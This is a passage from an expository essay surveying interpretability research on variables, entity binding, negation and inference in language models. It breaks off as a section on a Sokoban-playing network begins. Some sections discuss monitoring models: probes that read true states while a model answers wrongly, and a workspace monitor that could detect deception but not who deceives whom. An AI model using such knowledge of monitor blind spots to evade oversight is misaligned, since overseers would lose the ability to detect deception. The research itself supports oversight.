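It is not known how far the explanation applies to transformers and recurrent networks, which are more than lookup tables. If it does apply, it limits how a researcher could use a compositional code for plans. Even if the researcher could predict the regular code for "fetch the rope", a network that had not been trained on that combination might represent the plan irregularly, and a tool that looked for the predicted code would miss it.

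## Variables and abstract rules in language models

One way to test whether a network can extend a pattern to new combinations is to have it apply a rule to items that have nothing to do with each other. In this puzzle, the network has to complete the last line:

- iac ilege iac
- ptest yi ptest
- ks ixe …

The answer is "ks", because the last item in each line repeats the first (the ABA rule). Under the ABB rule, the last item repeats the second, so the answer would be "ixe". The items are tokens picked at random from a language model's vocabulary, so the model can't solve the puzzle by remembering which tokens usually go together. The psychologist Gary Marcus and others tested seven-month-old infants on such rules in 1999, as part of an argument that human thought involves symbols.

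### What makes a symbol a variable

A and B are variables, so each keeps its identity whatever its current value is. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes two properties of variables. The first is invariance, which means that the representation of A must be the same whether A stands for "iac" or "ks". The second is indirection, which means that the variable points to a value stored elsewhere. A cell reference in a spreadsheet has both properties. A formula that refers to B2 stays the same when someone types a new number into B2, and the program looks up the number in that cell.

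Like a variable, a category covers many things, but its members are fixed. "ptest" would belong to the category of nonsense words in every puzzle, even though it may be the value of A in one puzzle and of B in the next. A memorised pattern is even more limited, because a network that had stored only "iac ilege iac" could complete that line but not one beginning with "ks ixe".

Variables would be useful in plans because they can stand for objects the planner has not yet identified. For example, "Find whatever opens the door, then put it in the lock" refers to the same object twice, before the planner knows whether the object is a key or a card.

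### Three stages in Llama 3.1 70B

Yang and colleagues looked for variables in Llama 3.1 70B, a language model with public weights that solved 95 per cent of these puzzles after two examples. Their explanation concerns the model's attention heads, which copy information between tokens. A head computes a query, a key and a value for each token. It compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and earlier ones, then copies values from the tokens whose keys match best. The information a head uses to select a token can therefore differ from the information it copies.

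They proposed that the model solves the puzzle in three stages:

1. Symbol abstraction heads, in the early layers, turn tokens into variables. At the second "iac", the query matches the key of the first "iac" because the tokens are the same. But the value that the head copies records only that the matching token came first in its line. The result is a code for A, and "ptest" would produce the same one.
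2. Symbolic induction heads, in the middle layers, predict the next variable. An ordinary induction head continues a repeated sequence of tokens by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what followed it. A symbolic induction head continues a sequence of variables. After "ks ixe", it attends to the last items of the earlier lines, where the variable was A, and predicts A.
3. Retrieval heads, in the later layers, turn the variable back into a token. They use A as a pointer to the first item of the current line and copy "ks".

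### Evidence for the stages

To find the heads, Yang and colleagues paired the puzzle with another that uses the same tokens: "ilege iac iac", "yi ptest ptest", "ixe ks …". This one follows the ABB rule, but its answer is also "ks". The complete lines of both puzzles end in the same tokens, which stand for A in one and B in the other. The researchers copied a head's output at those tokens from the ABB puzzle into the ABA puzzle. If the output held only the token, nothing should change. If it held the variable, the model's preference should shift from "ks" towards "ixe". They measured the shift as

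score = ("ixe" − "ks" after the swap) − ("ixe" − "ks" before the swap)

where each word stands for the number that the model assigns to that answer before converting these numbers into probabilities. A small set of heads in the early layers produced the predicted shift. The same swap at the end of the prompt identified heads in the middle layers. To find retrieval heads, they used two ABA puzzles that differed only in the order of the last two tokens, so that the answer changed but the variable did not. This identified heads in later layers.

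The heads also appear to be necessary. Switching off the highest-scoring heads of any one type quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. Switching off low-scoring heads in the same layers had this effect only when hardly any heads were left. The attention patterns also fitted the proposal. For example, symbol abstraction heads attended from the last item of a line mainly to the first item under ABA and to the second under ABB.

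Yang and colleagues then compared the heads' outputs across many puzzles. A head that represents variables should produce similar outputs whenever the variable is the same, while one that represents tokens should do so whenever the token is the same. The table gives the correlation between the observed similarities and each prediction.

| Type of head | Prediction for variables | Prediction for tokens |
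|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Symbolic induction | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Retrieval | 0.11 | 0.35 |

The symbol abstraction heads evidently keep some information about the token. But a linear probe trained to tell A from B was 98.6 per cent accurate on their outputs for puzzles that shared no tokens with its training set. The accuracy for symbolic induction heads was 98.1 per cent. Part of each output must therefore be nearly the same whatever the tokens are. In the first version of their paper, Yang and colleagues concluded that the model probably only approximates the three-stage procedure. They suggested that this might explain why language models, like people, reason better about some subjects than others.

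They found all three types of head in eight other models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. The exceptions were four versions of GPT-2, which did poorly on the puzzles and had few or no symbol abstraction heads.

Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, tested the stages in smaller models. Gemma 2-2B solved 17 per cent of ABA puzzles after one example and 99 per cent after ten. Largely the same heads were involved in both cases, but their effects were up to eight times stronger after ten examples. Copying their outputs from ten-example prompts into one-example prompts raised accuracy from 17 to 88 per cent. Wessel then removed the examples, leaving only a line such as "ks ixe …", and added a vector that summarised the heads' outputs under the ABA rule. This raised the rate at which the model followed the rule from 1 to 86 per cent. With the retrieval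 heads switched off, the model followed it only 13 per cent of the time. This is good evidence of indirection, because the vector supplied the rule but the model still needed a separate step to find the token.

The evidence for invariance was more mixed. Wessel copied the outputs of symbolic induction heads between puzzles that had no tokens in common. In Llama 3.1 8B, this worked as well as copying between puzzles with shared tokens. On the ABA rule, it was about 69 per cent as effective as shared-token copying in Gemma and 52 per cent as effective in Qwen 3-4B.

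A is also always the first item of a line and B always the second, so most of these results can't distinguish a code for A from a code for "first position". Wessel describes the task as essentially a three-column table with a copying operation. A position can still serve as a very simple variable, as the spreadsheet shows. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (Wu, Geiger and Millière, 2025) uses a harder task, with short programs containing lines such as "a = 7", "b = a" and "c = b". To find the value of c, a network has to follow the chain back to 7. Chains can have up to four steps, and the programs also contain irrelevant chains. A transformer trained from scratch first guessed numbers at random, then relied on a rough heuristic that favoured early lines, and finally learned to follow the chains systematically.

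### Varying the training data

The heads in Llama emerged during training, but its training data is too large and varied to identify what produced them. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) therefore trained small networks only on these puzzles. Each puzzle had one complete line and one line to finish. The standard network was a 12-layer transformer with the same design as the smallest GPT-2.

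To detect variables, they used an intervention that swaps roles. They averaged the network's activations at the end of the complete line over many ABA puzzles to get a vector *e*_A, and did the same for ABB puzzles to get *e*_B. Both averages came from the same tokens, so the difference between them should reflect only the rule. Then they gave the network a new ABA puzzle and changed the activation vector *z* at that position, in every layer at once:

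*z* → *z* − *e*_A + *e*_B

The flip rate is the share of puzzles for which the network then gives the answer that the opposite rule requires. More varied training data raised it in four ways:

| What varied in training | Least varied | Flip rate | More varied | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of different puzzles | 200 | near 0% | 100,000 | 100% |
| Share of tokens restricted to one role | 100% | near 0% | 0% | 98% |
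| Size of vocabulary | 50 tokens | 0% | 500 tokens | close to 100% |
| Number of rules (with 100 tokens) | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |

The networks trained on few puzzles mostly memorised them and failed on new ones, so their low flip rates are not surprising. The result for restricted tokens is more informative. When every token appeared only as A or only as B, a network could learn two categories and a shortcut, which was to repeat the first item of the next line if the complete line ended in a token from the A group. Networks trained this way did almost perfectly on new puzzles that kept the restriction. When Li and Webb reversed the groups, those with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed, as expected if they had learned categories instead of variables. Networks with a larger vocabulary passed the reversed test even when every token had been restricted. The result for the number of rules is harder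 to interpret because the lines also differed in length, with three items for the two rules and five for the ten.

### Variables that appear late

The networks with a vocabulary of 50 tokens had a flip rate of zero when they first reached 95 per cent accuracy. Li and Webb kept training them, and the flip rate rose sharply after about 6.5 times as many steps as the networks had needed to reach that accuracy. Accuracy on ordinary puzzles was therefore not enough to tell which method a network was using. Li and Webb liken the change to grokking, which Power and others described in 2022. In grokking, a network begins to solve unseen problems long after it has fitted its training examples, whereas Li and Webb's networks could already solve unseen puzzles before the flip rate rose.

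A much smaller network, with two layers and about half a million weights instead of 86 million, skipped the first phase. It took longer to become accurate, but its flip rate was already 96 per cent when it did. Li and Webb think the network had too little capacity for the statistical solution. If so, a larger network may be slower to develop variables when its data is not varied enough to require them.

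The networks had symbol abstraction heads but neither of the later types, and they applied the rule by rotation instead. At the end of the puzzle, the early layers hold "ks" and "ixe" in separate sets of directions, one for A and one for B. If the rule is ABA, later layers rotate these so that "ks" ends up in the directions that determine the output. If the rule is ABB, "ixe" is already in those directions, so no rotation is needed.

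Li and Webb checked this by training probes on puzzles with one rule and testing them on the other. In the first five layers, the probes always identified which token had the role of A or B. From the eighth layer onward, they always identified which token was the right answer. This mechanism seems to have invariance but less indirection than Llama's, since it moves the values themselves instead of using a variable to look one up. Li and Webb suspect that retrieval would require more varied rules, or more uncertainty about which rule applies, but they have not tested this.

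The flip rate is also weaker evidence of variables than it may seem. With only two rules, "the last item is A" and "the rule is ABA" are equivalent, so a network could have a high flip rate by switching between two procedures, without having reusable symbols for A and B. The probe results add evidence for variables because they show separate codes for the two roles in the unfinished line.

### Whether symbols must be built in

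Yang and colleagues contrast their findings with the claim, which they attribute to Marcus among others, that neural networks need innate symbolic machinery to reason abstractly as people do. But they also raise the possibility that the transformer already has this machinery. Attention compares tokens with each other, which suits rules about sameness, and it separates keys and queries from values, which suits indirection.

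Li and Webb tested it by removing such features one at a time. They gave each position its own weights in the parts of the layers outside attention, forced queries, keys and values to be identical, or replaced the usual comparison of queries and keys with a small learned network. The flip rate was 100 per cent after each of the first two changes and about 90 per cent after the third. They also trained a multilayer perceptron, a network without attention that receives all the tokens as one long vector. It took about 40,000 training steps to master the puzzles, twice as many as the transformer, but its flip rate was 100 per cent in all five runs.

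This is strong evidence that attention is not necessary for this task, although nobody yet knows how the perceptron solves it. The input format made the task easier, because the puzzle arrived as separate tokens in fixed places and a shared table gave each token the same starting vector wherever it occurred. An infant, by contrast, has to work out from sound alone that two syllables are the same.

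The experiments also show that a network can learn something like a variable, so a system can have symbols that aren't innate. But they don't show that people learn symbols, because Li and Webb's networks needed tens of thousands of puzzles of a single kind, while the infants were only seven months old. Similarly, Griffiths and colleagues cite estimates that people learn language from 10 million to 100 million words, whereas language models learn from trillions, and models trained on as little data as a child receives did not yet have strong symbolic abilities.

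A nativist can also reply that the symbols were already in the training data. Li and Webb's program made the puzzles by replacing A and B with random tokens, so the rules and variables existed before the network did. Large language models learn from text, mathematics and computer code, which people produced using symbolic systems. Griffiths and colleagues ask whether a network could develop such abilities without so much experience of symbolic systems, and leave the question open.

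The reply is right that the structure has to come from somewhere, but it implies that the learner need not supply it. The puzzles also contain no token for A or B, so the network has to find the variables itself. The networks with 50 tokens received puzzles made by the same kind of program, but at first they solved them without variables. Whether a network uses variables seems to depend on whether the data allows an easier solution.

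Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, provide independent evidence for this. They trained small transformers on the products of elements in groups. A group is a set with an operation that obeys certain laws, such as the hours on a clock under addition. In earlier studies, each token always stood for the same element, and networks learned geometric codes for the elements. Todd and colleagues reassigned the tokens at random for every sequence, so a token's meaning depended entirely on the other products in the sequence. Their networks instead learned rule-like strategies, such as identifying the element that leaves others unchanged, and did almost perfectly on groups that were not in their training data.

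Some of the strategies were only rules of thumb. One attention head copied the answer to "ck" when the question was "kc", even in groups where the order matters and the copied answer can be wrong.

### Variables tied to a task

In a language of thought, the same symbol should be able to appear in many different thoughts. The variables in these puzzles might be useful only for completing lists of tokens.

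Yang and colleagues found the same sequence of three stages when Llama 3.1 70B performed two other tasks. One was to continue changes to strings of letters, such as "i j k" becoming "i j l", and the other was to complete pairs of synonyms or antonyms. In the letter task, the model seemed to retrieve a letter first and work out its successor or predecessor in later layers, which suggests it can apply an operation to whatever value it has retrieved.

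But the model often used different heads for different tasks. The correlation between a head's scores on two tasks ranged from −0.10 to 0.43, depending on the tasks and the type of head. Even within the word task, the symbolic induction heads that mattered for synonyms tended not to matter for antonyms (correlation −0.63). The model seems to have several versions of one procedure. These versions could still use the same representations, since different heads can write the same vector.

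Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, compared the codes themselves, though for relations between words rather than for A and B. They studied function vectors, which are sums of the outputs of heads that help a model work out a task from examples. In Yang and colleagues' puzzles, the heads that produce function vectors were largely the symbolic induction heads (their scores correlated at 0.86). Opiełka and colleagues extracted function vectors for seven relations, such as "opposite of", from English examples, French examples and multiple-choice questions. For a single relation, the vectors from open-ended questions were nearly at right angles to those from multiple-choice questions.

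The difference affected the model's output. Opiełka and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B an ambiguous prompt that ended with "salty" and added the function vector for "opposite of". The vector from English examples made "sweet" much more likely. The one from French examples favoured the beginnings of French words, and the one from multiple-choice questions favoured an opening bracket.

They also found heads whose outputs represented a relation in much the same way in every format. Adding vectors from these heads made "sweet" more likely whichever format the vectors came from, although the effects were usually smaller than those of function vectors in a matching format. The two sets of heads hardly overlapped, and their top fives had no heads in common in any of the four models tested. Language models can therefore have fairly abstract codes for relations, but they rely mostly on different, less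 abstract codes when they learn a task from examples. If the same is true of A and B, the variables that produce the answers to these puzzles are less general than a language of thought requires.

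## Propositions, logical operators and inference

A proposition, such as "Greg lives in Italy", can be true or false, whereas a variable such as A only has a value. A planner needs propositions when its plan depends on facts about the world. To follow "If Greg lives in Italy, phone him tonight", it has to represent the condition, connect it to an action with "if", and, once it learns that Greg lives in Italy, conclude that it should phone him tonight. These abilities correspond to the three most sentence-like properties of a language of thought: predicate-argument structure, logical operators and inferential promiscuity.

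### From active concepts to propositions

Suppose a language model has read "Greg lives in Italy, Alice in France", and probes on its activations detect the concepts Greg, Alice, Italy, France and living. The probes would give the same result if the text said that Greg lived in France and Alice in Italy. To represent the propositions LivesIn(Greg, Italy) and LivesIn(Alice, France), the model also has to record which country goes with which person.

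In the language models BART and T5, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, found that a linear probe could read the current properties and relations of each entity in a text. Changing these representations had predictable effects on what the models wrote. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, then proposed a mechanism by which models keep the pairs apart:

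1. The model gives each pair a binding identifier, a kind of tag that does not depend on the names or countries. Greg and Italy might get tag 0, and Alice and France tag 1.
2. At the token "Greg", the activations hold both Greg and tag 0.
3. At the token "Italy", they hold both Italy and tag 0.
4. To answer "Where does Greg live?", the model looks for the country with the same tag as Greg.

Feng and Steinhardt found that the model simply adds the vector for the tag to the vector for the word:

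activation at "Greg" = *f*(Greg) + *b*(0)

Addition solves the binding problem here because each word has its own token, so Greg's tag never mixes with Alice's. Addition would not work if the model kept the whole text in one vector.

To test the mechanism, Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two tags in LLaMA 30B, an early language model with public weights, and used it to swap the tags of the two countries while leaving the countries themselves in place. The model's answers agreed with the text at least 99 per cent of the time before the swap and at most 3 per cent afterwards, because the model now placed each person in the other's country. Swapping the tags of both the countries and the people returned accuracy to at least 97 per cent, because the two changes cancelled out. Using random vectors of the same size instead had almost no effect.

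The tags also worked outside the task they came from. In texts with three pairs, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the tags with tags from another task. Tags from a task about coloured shapes gave 71 per cent accuracy, compared with 88 per cent for tags from the original task and 33 per cent for guessing. The mechanism was more reliable in larger models, but a model used a different method for one question-answering task.

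### Reading out propositions with probes

A probe for every possible proposition would be impractical, because there are far too many. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, instead trained probes for the parts and used the binding tags to assemble them. They gave Tulu 2 13B, a version of Llama 2, texts about two people, each with a country, an occupation and a favourite food. Their method has three steps:

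1. Detect the words. One linear probe looks for names, another for countries, and so on. At each token, a probe reports the best match, or nothing if no match is strong enough.
2. Find where the model stores the tags. The researchers moved the tags of two pairs to their midpoint, so that the model could only guess who lived where. They then calculated which small changes to a person and a country together would restore the right answers. Fifty of the 5,120 dimensions were enough to hold the tags.
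3. Join the parts. For each country, occupation or food, choose the person whose activations are most similar to it in those fifty dimensions. If Italy matches Greg best, the result is LivesIn(Greg, Italy).

The researchers trained the probes only on simple English sentences, then tested them on short stories and their Spanish translations. They compared the probes' outputs with the model's answers to questions about the text. In the table, "all six" is the share of texts for which a method found exactly the right six propositions. "Overlap" is the number of propositions in both the method's set and the correct set, divided by the number in either set.

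| Text | Model's answers: all six | Overlap | Probes: all six | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple sentences | 100% | 1.00 | 97% | 0.99 |
| Short stories | 93% | 0.98 | 55% | 0.90 |
| Spanish stories | 40% | 0.78 | 26% | 0.78 |
| Simple sentences, after "Always answer the opposite" | 7% | 0.49 | 98% | 0.99 |
| Short stories, after the same instruction | 4% | 0.48 | 55% | 0.90 |
| Spanish stories, after training to answer wrongly in Spanish | 0% | 0.00 | 9% | 0.68 |

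In the last three rows, the model's answers were mostly or entirely wrong, while the probes did much better. In another test, the text gave someone a gender that went against the stereotype for their occupation. Both the model's answers and the probes were biased towards the stereotype, but the probes less so. Feng and colleagues conclude that models often represent a text faithfully even when their answers are not faithful to it.

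This is encouraging for monitoring models, but the first two manipulations are not very demanding tests, because a model generally has to know the right answer to avoid it on purpose. The probes also show only what the text states, not whether the model believes it, which is a question about propositional attitudes.

A more serious limitation is that the probes do not detect the predicate. Each kind of attribute in these texts appeared with only one predicate, so the method assigned LivesIn whenever it found a country. It could not have distinguished "Greg lives in Italy" from "Greg has left Italy". The experiments are therefore good evidence that models bind arguments together, but not that they represent the relation between those arguments as a separate constituent. The fifty dimensions also did not clearly separate the second and third people when a text described three.

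### How models look up what they have bound

Later work has shown that a matching tag is only part of how models find the answer. By 2025 the prevailing view was that models retrieved the members of a pair by its position in the list (second, for example). *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) found that position alone works for short lists but not for long ones, where models combine it with two other methods.

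To separate the three, they gave a model the text "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea" and asked what Tim loves. They then ran it on a second text, in which Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asked what Ann loves. Just before the model retrieved its answer to the first question, they replaced the activations at the last token with those from the second run. The new answer depends on what those activations contain:

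- If they contain the position of the pair, which is second, the answer is "jam".
- If they contain the name in the question, Ann, the answer is "ale", which Ann loves in the first text.
- If they contain a pointer to the answer, "pie", the model looks for "pie" in the first text and answers "pie".

Each of these outcomes occurred. In lists of 20 groups, position almost alone determined the answer for the first and last groups. For groups in the middle, it accounted for only about 20 per cent of the responses of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Many of the other responses came from groups near the right position, which suggests that the model located the position only roughly. The name and the pointer gave more precise information. A formula that combined all three methods predicted probabilities for the model's answers that had a similarity of 0.95 to the actual ones, where 1 is a perfect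 match. A formula based on position alone scored 0.44, worse than treating every answer as equally likely (0.50). Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same pattern in nine models with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters.

The model needs the pointer to answer a question like "Who loves tea?" The vectors at "Tim" can't contain anything about tea, because "tea" comes later in the text, so the model must first use "tea" to find a pointer to Tim and then follow it. To check that the pointer wasn't just the answer, Gur-Arieh and colleagues copied a pointer to "cod" into a run whose text did not mention cod. The model did not answer "cod", but it did when they copied the activations from one layer later, after the model had retrieved the answer.

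A conventional symbol system can look up the tenth entry in a table as reliably as the first, so the blurred middle positions are evidence against the idea that these models are exact symbol systems. They are only weak evidence against the idea that the models have bound representations at all. People also remember the beginning and end of a list better than the middle, and psychologists don't usually conclude from this that people can't represent who loves what.

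*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) describes a subspace that holds bindings and keeps its overall structure when the text is shuffled. But its position varies between texts, so one has to shift it by a fixed vector to match the codes from one text to those from another. A probe for bindings may therefore need recalibration for each text, even if the code itself is regular.

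### Who did what to whom

All these experiments pair a person with a food or a place, so it is clear which of the two loves the other. In "The doctor treated the nurse", either person could give the treatment, and a tag that only marks the two as belonging together would not show who treated whom.

Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) tested in *A Bag of Concepts?* whether such roles are present in a part of the activations that seems well suited to monitoring. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) had identified this part in Anthropic's Claude models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For every token in the vocabulary, they found the direction that, on average, makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later. Only a few of these directions are strongly active at any time. Together they form what the researchers call a workspace.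 It accounts for no more than 10 per cent of the variation in the activations. When a model reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", for example, the direction for "spider" becomes active, although neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word.

People can read the workspace directly because its directions correspond to words. But a plan by the model to deceive its user involves the same concepts as a plan by the user to deceive the model. To test whether the workspace distinguishes such cases, Dawlah and colleagues wrote sentences about pairs such as doctor and nurse, varying the word order and grammar so that neither would reveal the roles. They then trained linear probes to tell whether a person was acting or being acted upon, where guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

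| Activations at the end of the sentence | Qwen 3.6 27B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 98.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Outside the workspace | 98.4% | 94.9% | 97.4% |
| Random part, as large as the workspace | 64.3% | 58.9% | 59.0% |
| Workspace | 58.7% | 57.3% | 57.4% |

The models clearly encode who did what, but almost none of that information is in the workspace, the part that is easiest to read. More complex probes did not help. A monitor that read only the workspace would detect that the model was representing deception, but it could not reliably identify who was deceiving whom.

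The high scores come from probes trained and tested on the same pairs of people. Dawlah and colleagues also trained probes on two pairs and tested them on a third. At the end of the sentence, even probes with access to all the activations were right only 28 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing. The researchers attribute this to their set-up. At the token for the person, accuracy on the new pair was at best about 64 per cent. These results don't show that a model has one code for "the one acting" whoever fills the role, but they don't rule it out either. If a model combined the role and the person with a tensor product, "doctor as the one acting" and "driver as the one acting" would have different directions, and a linear probe trained on doctors would fail on drivers.

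Removing the workspace's ten most active directions also had mixed results. In Gemma 3 27B, removing them at the person's token reduced accuracy on questions about roles from 99 to 74 per cent, while accuracy on another question about the same people stayed at 92 per cent. In the other two models, the removal caused no damage specific to roles. The workspace may therefore contribute to binding in some models, even though the probes could not decode roles from it.

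### What an inner "not" would have to do

A language model can respond to the word "not" without having a symbol for negation. It might have learned one pair at a time that "not open" goes with "closed" and "not alive" with "dead". A symbol for negation would have to work on any proposition, including unfamiliar ones, and the proposition would have to keep the same representation whether or not it was negated. The symbol would also need a scope. A red circle does not fit "not (blue or a circle)", but it does fit "(not blue) or a circle". These two rules contain the same words, so a system that registered only the presence of a negation could not tell them apart.

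"And" and "or" would have to meet the same conditions, with two propositions instead of one. "All" also requires a variable. "All the doors are locked" means that "x is locked" is true whichever door x stands for.

Some of the most suggestive evidence about negation comes from research on truth. Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler, in *Truth Is Universal* (2024), found that two directions separated true statements from false ones in several language models. Roughly,

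activation = constant + τ*g* + τ*p* *q*

where τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, *p* is 1 for an ordinary statement and −1 for a negated one, and *g* and *q* are the two directions. "Paris is in France" has τ = 1 and *p* = 1, so τ*p* = 1. "Paris is not in France" has τ = −1 and *p* = −1, so τ*p* is again 1. The direction *g* therefore shows whether the whole statement is true, and *q* shows whether the part without "not" is true.

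This explains why earlier probes for truth often failed on negated sentences. Suppose a probe trained only on ordinary statements has learned to add the two signals. It outputs 2 for a true ordinary statement and −2 for a false one, but 0 for every negated statement, because the signals cancel. We would also expect the two directions if a model computed the truth of a negation from the truth of the statement it negates. But being able to read both truth values doesn't show that the model derives one from the other, and simple factual statements don't test the scope of negation.

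*Compositional Representations of Logic in Large Language Models* (2025) looked for operators more directly, using a task that psychologists have given to people. The model sees labeled objects and has to work out a rule that explains the labels, such as "blue or a circle". It then labels a new object and states the rule. In preliminary tests with two rules, "not a circle" and "blue or a circle", interventions that reversed the label never changed the stated rule. If a single inner rule produced both the label and the statement, the interventions should have changed both at least sometimes.

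Changing the object to be labelled changed the model's stated rule about 80 per cent of the time, even though a new object without a label provides no evidence about the rule. Replacing the model's own label with the opposite one changed the rule about 90 per cent of the time. The model often seems to have made up a rule to justify the label it had just given.

This is a reason to distrust the explanation, but only weak evidence against inner operators. The model was a small version of Llama 3.1, and small models had already struggled to label objects and state rules at the same time. People also fail in this way. In 1977 Arthur Reber and Selma Lewis found that people who had become good at judging whether strings of letters followed a hidden grammar often could not explain their choices, or gave irrelevant reasons.

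A second experiment was to test the operators themselves, but its results were still pending. Its rule was "yellow or a circle, but not both", which a model might treat as one indivisible operation or build from "or", "and" and "not". Both possibilities give the same labels, so telling them apart requires intervening on a step that exists in only one of them. For example, if the model separately computes whether an object is both yellow and a circle, replacing that result for a yellow square with the "yes" from a yellow circle should make the model reject the square, which it would otherwise accept. Even a positive result would need further checks, because a flexible enough search can match an algorithm to a network that does not use it.

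The direct evidence for inner operators is thus much weaker than the evidence for bound pairs, and it is weakest for "all" and "some". GPT-OSS could still solve syllogisms when McCoy and colleagues replaced its activations with tensor products. The replacements must therefore preserve the information the model needs to reason about such words, but the experiment doesn't show how the model uses that information.

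Some evidence also suggests that a concept can remain active when an instruction is meant to exclude it. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude models to copy an unrelated sentence while thinking about something, such as citrus fruits. The concept often appeared in the workspace, but almost never did without an instruction. Telling the models to ignore the concept made it appear less often than telling them to think about it, but more often than giving no instruction. The wording "don't think about" suppressed the concept less than "ignore" did. Psychologists know a similar effect in people, who find it hard not to think of a white bear when told not to. In both cases, finding the concept does not show whether it is something to pursue or avoid.

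### Facts that models could use in only one way

One test for inferential promiscuity is to give a system a piece of information once and see whether the system can use that information for purposes it was not trained on. A stricter test is to change the representation of the information in one place and see whether every conclusion that depends on it changes too. If the system had a separate copy for each purpose, only some conclusions would change.

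Early evidence suggested that language models did badly at inference. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and others described the "reversal curse", in which models trained on invented facts in one direction failed to answer questions in the other. GPT-4 showed a similar gap with real facts about celebrities and their parents, such as Tom Cruise and his mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer. It could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33 per cent of the time.

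If the model had stored a sentence such as MotherOf(Pfeiffer, Cruise), it should have been able to name either person when given the other. The reversal curse therefore counts against the view that models store their general knowledge as sentences in their weights. But models could reverse the fact when it was in the prompt, so the failure is little evidence about the format of their activations, where a plan would be. People show some of the same asymmetry, since most can recite the alphabet far more easily forwards than backwards, but they don't usually need to learn an ordinary fact separately in each direction.

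Models also had trouble combining two facts without writing down the step between them. In 2022 Ofir Press and others found that versions of GPT-3 failed to combine two facts about 40 per cent of the time, even when they could state both. In 2024 Mikita Balesni and others trained models, including GPT-4o, on pairs of invented facts. The models combined facts from different training documents no better than chance unless they wrote out their reasoning. They succeeded without writing it out when both facts had been in the same training document or were in the prompt.

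Of the failures in this section, this one seems to be the clearest evidence against a language of thought, at least for what models learn in training. A system that can combine any two sentences should be able to connect two facts even if they never appeared in the same training document. People also fail to connect facts they know, but they can often do it when asked the right question, whereas asking was not enough for these models.

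### Unwritten steps and shared concepts

More recent models can take unwritten steps, at least with familiar facts. In the question about the animal that spins webs, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged the workspace direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", and Claude's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, the new answer was the one that the exchange predicted 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. (These figures measure how often the intervention worked, not how often the models answered correctly.)

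Exchanging the animals worked at an earlier depth than exchanging the answers, by a median of about 17 per cent of the network's depth, so the model apparently identified the animal first and then worked out its number of legs. If the direction for "ant" already contained some "6", so that exchanging the animals inserted the answer directly, both exchanges should have taken effect at the same depth. Longer chains are possible too. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate results 21 and then 42, followed by the answer 49, became prominent in successively later layers.

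These results show that current models can represent an intermediate conclusion and use it without writing it down. They don't refute Balesni and others, because a model may have read about spiders, webs and eight legs in the same document many times.

Gurnee and colleagues also ran a test close to the stricter test of promiscuity. They asked the model for the capital, language and continent of France, and made the same swap each time, replacing the direction for "France" with the one for "China". The model then gave the capital, language and continent of China. They ran 192 such tests, using sixteen kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers. The predicted answer ranked first in 76 tests (40 per cent), and in 101 (53 per cent) when they doubled the strength of the swap. The swap worked best for countries and worst for number words.

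The failures occurred mostly when the original concept had been only weakly active in the workspace, so the model may have held the information somewhere else as well. In a clearer example from another experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and researchers replaced the concept "Spanish" with "French". When questioned, the model said that the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language. But it still wrote in Spanish when asked to continue the passage, and it could still detect when a French sentence interrupted the Spanish.

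The model evidently had more than one representation of the passage's language, and each served only some purposes. Strict inferential promiscuity would require more, but human knowledge is also divided in this way, since fluent speakers follow rules of grammar that they can't state. The division would matter for reading a model's plans, because changing "France" to "China" in the workspace might change everything the model says about its destination while a more automatic process still takes it to France.

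These results are also in tension with those on roles. The concepts in the workspace are available for many inferences, but concepts such as France and spiders are not propositions, and Dawlah and colleagues could hardly read from the workspace who did what to whom. The comparison is imperfect because they studied different models and, in their main tests, only one layer at a time. A better test of propositional thought would be to replace the representation of "the guard has the key" with that of "the key has the guard's name on it", or to swap the deceiver and the deceived, and then ask several questions whose answers depend on the change. If one edit changed all the answers correctly, that would be evidence of predicate-argument structure and inferential promiscuity in the same representation.

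## How a Sokoban-playing network represents its plan

The experiments described so far mostly concern what a model has read. The most detailed evidence about how a network represents what it will do comes from much smaller networks that play a puzzle game called Sokoban. In 2024, Erik Jenner and others found signs of learned look-ahead in a network that plays chess.

### The game and the network

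In Sokoban, a player moves around a walled grid one square at a time and has to push every box onto a target. The player can push only one box at a time and can never pull. A box pushed into a corner is stuck there, so one careless push can make a level impossible to solve. Standard levels have four boxes and four targets in an eight-by-eight area.

The networks use a design that Arthur Guez and others introduced in 2019. Their memory has the shape of the board, with three layers that each hold 32 numbers for every square. Before each move, the network updates all three layers three times, and each round is called a tick. A layer updates each square by convolution, which combines the numbers at that square with those at the eight squares around it, using the same weights everywhere on the board. The memory carries over from one move to the next, which makes the network recurrent.

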